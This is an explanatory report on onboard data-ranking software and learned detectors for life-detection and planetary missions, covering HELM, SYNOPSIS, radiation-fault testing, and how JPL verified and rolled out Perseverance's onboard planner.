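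A companion program, FAME, tracks particles that glow under the suite's fluorescence microscope, either naturally or because a dye has attached to them. This can reveal cells that do not swim, though the dyes bind to molecules known from life on Earth. Another program, ACME, analyses data from the mass spectrometer, which can detect small molecules such as amino acids.

### How the software ranks a video

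HELM gives each video three ranking products. The science utility estimate measures how strong the evidence of swimming is. It takes the five best tracks, multiplies each one's probability of motility P by its duration d in frames, and divides the total by the highest value possible for a video of n frames:

Utility = (P₁d₁ + P₂d₂ + P₃d₃ + P₄d₄ + P₅d₅) / 5n

If the five best tracks in a 300-frame video each last 150 frames and have a probability of 0.6, the utility is 450/1,500 = 0.3. The data quality estimate combines checks for problems such as vibration, dropped frames and overcrowding. The diversity descriptor is a set of nine numbers that summarise the particles' sizes, speeds and displacements.

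A ranking program called JEWEL combines the three:

Priority = utility × quality × [(1 − α) + α(1 − s)]

Here s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the video and the most similar one already sent. Operators set α between 0 and 1 to control how much that similarity counts. Suppose video A has a utility of 0.8 but closely resembles an earlier one (s = 0.9), while video B has a utility of 0.3 and is quite different (s = 0.2). Both have perfect quality. A goes first if α is 0, but if α is 1, A's priority falls to 0.08, below B's 0.24, so B goes first.

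This formula can miss something unknown because it multiplies by utility, so a very strange video with almost no recognised swimming stays near the bottom even when α is 1. The team also tried ranking by diversity alone, which moved seawater samples with large, fast particles up the list. Operators would have to choose that setting before they knew what they might find with it.

### Tests in simulation, the laboratory and a salty lake

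The team generated 360 simulated videos with different amounts of noise and crowding. Crowding reduced tracking performance the most, by more than half, even when the particles stood out clearly from the background. The software mixes up particles when they often cross paths.

The laboratory test used 41 videos of real microbes and water samples, selected because they had no instrument faults. HELM's tracks covered 84.7% of the hand-marked ones on average, above the 50% required. It produced 8.45 false track points per frame in uncrowded videos, under the limit of 10. It scored only 0.57 on a stricter measure of how closely the tracks matched, where 1 is perfect.

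To check the ranking, the team compared HELM's order with the order given by human labels. The two agreed on roughly three-quarters of all pairs of videos (Kendall's τ = 0.53). HELM could do worse on new data, because the team had tuned the tracker on some of the same videos.

One of the errors is especially relevant to unfamiliar life. In a video with ten swimmers, five were visible throughout, so the correct utility was 1. HELM's five best tracks each covered only about 200 of the 300 frames and received probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6, for a utility of about a third. The particles were faint and sometimes overlapped, but they also moved in slow curves that were rare in the training data. The designers wanted to detect any movement that drifting and random jostling could not explain, but the classifier gave lower probabilities to an unusual way of swimming, even though the swimmers came from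 Earth.

The team then spent a week at Mono Lake in California, whose salty water resembles what they expect on Europa or Enceladus. The samples were far more crowded than HELM was designed for, which made its tracking less accurate. In several hours of video, the team found only two organisms that were clearly swimming, visible for 12 seconds in total. They spotted both within about ten minutes by looking at HELM's colour-coded summary images. The simple summaries therefore worked well in the field, but the learned classifier did not get a fair test. The team diluted a sample on the last day, but an instrument fault spoiled the recording. Nobody labelled the field videos, so the number of swimmers the team missed is unknown. FAME worked better, because few of the particles glowed strongly. It detected about 23 times as many glowing particles at 5 metres deep as at 35, as expected for algae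 that need light.

HELM took 125 seconds to process a 20-second video on the field computer, and the classifier took only 0.2 seconds of that. Wronkiewicz and colleagues assume that older flight processors would be 10 times slower, but the study they rely on found them 50 times slower overall, which would mean about 1.7 hours per video. Memory could be a bigger obstacle, because HELM used up to 1.9 gigabytes and computers with those processors typically have only megabytes.

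The design also depends on several assumptions about the life it is looking for:

- A sample that contains life contains more than one organism. A single swimmer, tracked perfectly for the whole video, has a utility of only 0.2. Five drifting particles in a crowded sample could match that if HELM tracked each for 120 frames and gave it a probability of 0.5, although the quality check should lower the crowded video's priority.
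- Organisms move freely through the chamber. HELM could miss any that stay away from the central plane, where the image is sharp.
- Particles stay about 100 pixels apart, measure between 6 and 50 pixels across, and move less than 6 pixels per frame.
- Swimmers move differently from the particles around them. The classifier relies heavily on this comparison, so it would probably do worse if cells swam together like a school of fish, or if there were only one particle to track.

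### Ranking several instruments together

A life-detection mission would carry several such programs, and their outputs would have to share one downlink. SYNOPSIS, the ranking software introduced earlier, runs the programs, stores their results in one database and produces a single queue. Its formula is nearly the same as JEWEL's but has no quality term. SYNOPSIS then applies the scientists' rules for combining instruments.

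Wronkiewicz and colleagues tested SYNOPSIS on Curiosity data from 11 targets. They based utility on manganese, which can be a sign of past water, and diversity on eight other chemical components. One rule tripled the utility of a close-up image if the laser had found a lot of manganese at the same spot. SYNOPSIS moved the manganese-rich measurements and their images towards the front of the queue, while a first-come, first-served queue left them scattered. This shows that the software ranks data as instructed, but the team measured success largely with the same utility scores that SYNOPSIS used for ranking, so it was bound to accumulate utility faster. The gains in diversity were smaller and less consistent. The test also assumed that the rover could work out the chemical composition on board, which scientists normally do on Earth.

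SYNOPSIS works with two widely used flight software packages, and the team has commanded it in a simulated spacecraft. As of the 2025 paper, it had not yet reached level 5 on NASA's technology readiness scale, the level that major missions require before a proposal can include a new technology. Ranking became slow with more than about 100 items, and the team had yet to test it on flight-like processors. The code is public, and an April 2025 listing of NASA-AMMOS's *Science Yield improvemeNt via Onboard Prioritization and Summary of Information System (SYNOPSIS)* (2023) shows that it was last updated in September 2024.

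## What must be shown before a learned detector flies, and how does that compare with a planner?

Engineers will accept an onboard detector only if they have evidence that it works and that it cannot harm the spacecraft. JPL's projects gather this evidence in steps, from tests on stored data to supervised use in flight. Reading a learned detector's code does not provide it, because the detector's behaviour depends on fitted numbers.

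### From stored data to activation

Developers first test a learned detector on held-out data, which are labelled examples they did not use to fit or tune it. Neighbouring pixels in an image look similar, so a cloud detector trained on half of an image's pixels and tested on the other half will score better than it would on a new scene. Developers avoid this by holding back whole images. The test data should also resemble what the detector will receive in flight. Wagstaff and colleagues point out in their Europa Clipper study that data on board a spacecraft lack the calibration that scientists normally apply on the ground.

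The developers then set a threshold based on what will happen to the flagged data. If the spacecraft drops flagged images, as with EO-1's cloud detectors, precision matters most. If flagged images only move up the queue, a false alarm delays other data, so the developers can accept more false alarms to raise recall.

A trial on a flight-like processor with a fixed memory limit can reveal problems that don't appear on a desktop computer. A trial of this kind showed how slowly the mineral detector RX would run on Clipper.

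The detector must also tolerate the bit flips that radiation causes in memory. Flipping the lowest bit of an eight-bit number changes its value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128. Wagstaff and Bornstein (2009) wrote BITFLIPS, a simulator that flips bits at a chosen rate while a program runs. In *K-means in Space*, they used it to test k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a set number of groups. The algorithm assigns each item to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

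On a standard set of 150 flower measurements, accuracy did not fall at the error rate of ordinary commercial memory in low Earth orbit, about one flip per 100,000 bits per day, but it collapsed above roughly seven times that rate. These tests used a 3 GHz processor. A 133 MHz flight processor would take much longer, giving radiation more time to corrupt the data, and Wagstaff and Bornstein estimated that it would probably need radiation-tolerant memory for the same task.

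Errors in the group centres did much more harm than errors in the list of assignments, even though the centres took up only 48 bytes and the list 600, because one wrong centre can misplace many items. A version of k-means designed to run faster, and so to spend less time exposed to errors, was more fragile. It used the centres to rule out options early, so a corrupted centre could permanently eliminate the right answer. Engineers therefore have to test the exact version that will fly.

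Granat, Wagstaff and colleagues, in *Simulating and Detecting Radiation-Induced Errors for Onboard Machine Learning*, tried to catch errors as they happen by building checks into the calculations. For example, a program can work out the column totals of a matrix product directly from the inputs and compare them with the totals of its answer. Wagstaff, Bornstein and colleagues tested such checks on a support vector machine analysing data from the Mars Odyssey orbiter. The checks worked very well for matrix multiplication but less well for the Gaussian kernel, a formula that measures how similar two examples are. Such checks can only confirm the arithmetic, and a classifier can make a wrong detection even when its arithmetic is correct. Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Space*, still found that researchers had not studied radiation's effects on machine learning models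 well.

Engineers also isolate the detector so that it cannot disrupt critical software if it crashes or gives wrong results. Wagstaff and colleagues considered running their Clipper detectors, most of which were hand-set rules, either inside each instrument or on the main processor. They preferred the main processor, which can reserve memory and computing time for each program so that one cannot disrupt another. Some instruments had only a special-purpose chip for collecting data, and detectors inside the instruments could not easily share results. The detectors would change only the order in which the spacecraft sent its stored data.

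The team would probably have left the detectors off during the first flyby, used its data to evaluate and adjust them on Earth, and turned them on only if they performed well. The data would be good for testing for false alarms, such as sunlit ice above the heat detector's 140 K threshold. But if no plume erupted during that flyby, the team could not use the data to measure how many real plumes the plume detector would miss.

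Wagstaff and colleagues found that missions were most likely to adopt simple methods that people outside computer science could understand. They also planned to report results in terms that mattered to mission engineers, such as the number of flybys needed to meet the science goals. Risk was the overriding concern. Engineers cannot model every outcome in advance if a spacecraft's actions depend on what it finds, so a new capability must offer a large benefit to justify any added risk. A slight improvement over a simple rule is therefore not enough to justify a complex learned detector.

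### Keeping scientists in control

Tests before launch cannot cover everything a detector might meet at an unexplored moon. Wronkiewicz and colleagues therefore propose six requirements to help scientists trust OSIA and correct it during a mission. They include the safeguards described earlier: overlapping extractions in each summary, some raw data that scientists can reanalyse as methods improve, and priority for scientists' own requests. The remaining three requirements are:

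- The ranking should consider the scientists' stated targets, the differences between observations, and what has already reached Earth.
- The software should report enough about how it treated the data for operators to recognise when it needs new settings, for example because an instrument has changed.
- Each extracted measurement should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, which can also reveal that the onboard model does not fit the data.

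None of the six sets a minimum precision or recall. They would help scientists notice a poorly performing detector and work around it.

The requirements are meant to address an objection that Wronkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, that this software stands between scientists and their raw observations. Their answer relies on the raw samples and priority requests, and on the spacecraft keeping lower-ranked data in case it can be sent later. The spacecraft can keep that data only while it has room. Clipper's 2019 plan allowed for 550 gigabits of storage and about 100 gigabits of transmission after each flyby. If the spacecraft collected 200 gigabits per flyby, its storage would fill up during the fifth, and it would have to delete data or stop recording.

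Scientists would face a similar loss without onboard analysis. By default, the Clipper team assigns each observation a priority before the spacecraft makes it, so they decide what to send first without having seen the data.

JPL has also tried a more general approach to trust, the Framework for Trusted AI, which is a set of recommended practices for building, assessing and controlling AI systems. The framework comes from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space. Mandrake, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework*, applied it to the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor and to MAARS, a suite of machine learning programs intended to make rovers safer and more productive. They also interviewed JPL staff who develop autonomous systems. They identified two barriers to adoption: it is difficult to ensure that the algorithms perform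 as intended, and users need to understand and trust how they work.

The collaboration led to a version of the framework for space missions. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (Amini, Ono and colleagues, 2022) relates the level of trust required in a system to how critical the system is to the mission and who has a stake in it. Software that helps keep a rover safe should therefore need stronger evidence than software that ranks microscope videos.

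### How JPL checked Perseverance's planner

Perseverance's On Board Planner is a useful comparison because it controls most of the rover's activities. Before it, operators scheduled every activity for a fixed time and left generous margins. On Curiosity, which used the same method, activities used on average 28% less than their allotted resources. The planner can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep to save energy.

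The scheduler in Perseverance's onboard planner follows handwritten rules, although Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) call the planner artificial intelligence in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The scheduler takes activities in order of priority, puts each in a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never goes back to try another arrangement. This can miss the best schedule, but it saves computing time on a 133 MHz processor that the planner shares with other critical software.

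The simple design also made the planner easier to check. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the team replaced one calculation with a table lookup, partly to guarantee that it would always finish. The team also built a model to predict how long each round of scheduling would take, which would have let the planner react sooner, but left the model out of the flight version because the gain did not justify the extra complexity and checking.

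*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how the team checked the planner's first release against 154 requirements, using 32 groups of tests. In one test, activity C could run only if A succeeded and B finished. D could run once C had either finished or been dropped from the schedule. An engineer deliberately made A fail. The planner correctly dropped C and still ran D, so one failure did not stop everything that followed.

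Engineers ran most tests in a software simulation that ran several times faster than real time. They ran others on a test rig with real flight computers or on JPL's near-identical copy of the rover. They also adapted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600, and simulated what would have happened with the planner in control. The team found and resolved 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious were in the control of heating. They fixed some anomalies in the software and dealt with others by giving operators a new rule to follow.

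The team also used informal methods, such as design reviews and reading through the code together. It made less use of formal methods, which prove properties of a program through mathematical analysis or systematic search. These were mainly tools that scan the code for errors or monitor its memory use. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, notes that even the space shuttle's heavily checked software had about 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines. At that rate, the planner's 56,000 lines would contain five or six.

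Testing began in October 2021, and the planner did not enter regular use until 5 October 2023. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the steps in between. In the first of several trials on Mars from May to July 2023, the planner had control for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities. The second trial added sleep, heating and communication, and the third gave the planner a whole sol of real work. In August, the operations team rehearsed the full process with the copy of the rover on Earth. The first release could change when activities ran but not their order. A later release could reorder activities and add optional ones, but JPL never switched on some other features because their benefits did not justify the effort of testing and adopting them.

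*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. No fault had forced a return to the old method. An informal analysis of more than 300 sols found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's planned activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. A gain above 7.7% is plausible because saved energy also lets the rover skip some recharging sols.

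### What engineers can specify and check

Operators can give a planner exact requirements, such as keeping the battery at or above 40% charge or taking certain images after a drive. The planner can check a proposed schedule against these requirements before acting on it, and revise the schedule if an activity runs late.

Nobody can write an equally complete definition of an interesting observation. Labelled examples serve as part of a learned detector's specification, and they may omit something important, as HELM's training data omitted microbes that swim in slow curves. The spacecraft also has no correct answer to check a detection against. It can reject an image that is too noisy or detect that radiation has corrupted a calculation, but it cannot confirm that a bright patch is a plume.

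The two also differ in what counts as thorough testing. The planner's engineers could list its capabilities, link a test to each requirement, and measure how much of the code their tests had run. Code coverage means little for a learned classifier, because a few images could run every branch of EO-1's small decision forest without showing whether it separated cloud from snow. The detector's developers need test examples that cover the conditions it will meet.

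The planner's engineers faced a similar problem, because the planner revises its schedule about 16 times per sol on average and they could test only a tiny share of the possible outcomes. They first intended to run many simulations with randomly varied conditions, but dropped the idea once they had about 500 sols of real plans. Reich and Chien say the random tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Both kinds of software therefore benefit from representative data, and the planner's team had far more of it than anyone has for Europa. Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024) write in *Autonomica* that the circumstances in which autonomy is most useful also make it hard to test.

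The planner's explicit constraints are only as reliable as the models behind them. Its heating calculations treat temperature as constant for ten minutes at a time, and it relies on estimates of how long each activity will take. A schedule can satisfy every constraint and still fail because a motor is colder than predicted. Waldram counts six incident reports of activities that failed under the new system, and attributes more of them to heating problems than to errors in the planner's code. Formal proof would not remove this weakness. Chien explains in the 2022 paper that engineers would need exact descriptions of the planner and of what makes a plan valid, and that those descriptions could be wrong.

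The clearest difference between a detector and a planner is how much harm an error can do. A wrong detection usually wastes downlink or loses an observation, while a wrong schedule could drain the battery or run a motor before it is warm enough. The difference is smaller if a detection can trigger a spacecraft action.

### When a detection triggers an action

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which ran on the EO-1 satellite from 2004 to 2017, connected a detector to a planner. One of its onboard detectors was a support vector machine, a learned classifier that could request another image when it detected an event such as ice thawing on a lake. CASPER, JPL's onboard planner, then decided whether and when the satellite could take the image.

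If the classifier mistook thin cloud for thawing ice, CASPER would add the unnecessary image only when it fitted the satellite's time, power and other constraints. A separate program, the executive, would check the commands before carrying them out. The satellite's basic flight software and hardware provided further protection, and operators followed their own safety procedures on the ground. Because several layers enforced the same safety rules, a mistaken request should have wasted at most an image and some downlink.

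The engineers also tested expected, abnormal and extreme scenarios, and reviewed more than 80 ways in which incorrect operation could harm the satellite. Chien reports that most of the problems in flight came from how the parts of the system worked together, and few were basic coding errors.

Some of the layers also depended on each other. The engineers automatically generated checks in the executive from CASPER's descriptions of activities and resources. This avoided copying mistakes, but an incorrect power figure in those descriptions could have caused errors in both programs. The safety layers also could not check whether a detection was real, so a detector with poor precision could have filled the schedule with useless images without breaking any safety rules. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* (Lin and Logsdon, 2026), a student review at NASA's Goddard Space Flight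 Center, similarly argues that evidence about a model alone does not automatically carry over to the full autonomous system.

Engineers can organise evidence about a whole system in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to the evidence for it. *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (Smith, Feather and colleagues, 2020) used one for planning software that JPL was adding to a CubeSat already in orbit. For a system like EO-1's, engineers could claim that a false detection cannot endanger the satellite and support that claim with tests of the safety layers. A separate claim that most detections are worth following up would need held-out data and flight results.

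Engineers can also check each output of a learned model instead of certifying the model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives that the rover completed in December 2025 along routes a generative AI model had proposed on Earth. JPL checked the commands in simulation before sending them. The ground team had time for this check and a simulator that could predict the rover's movements, but a detector that must react to a passing dust devil has only seconds, and no simulator can check whether the dust devil is real.
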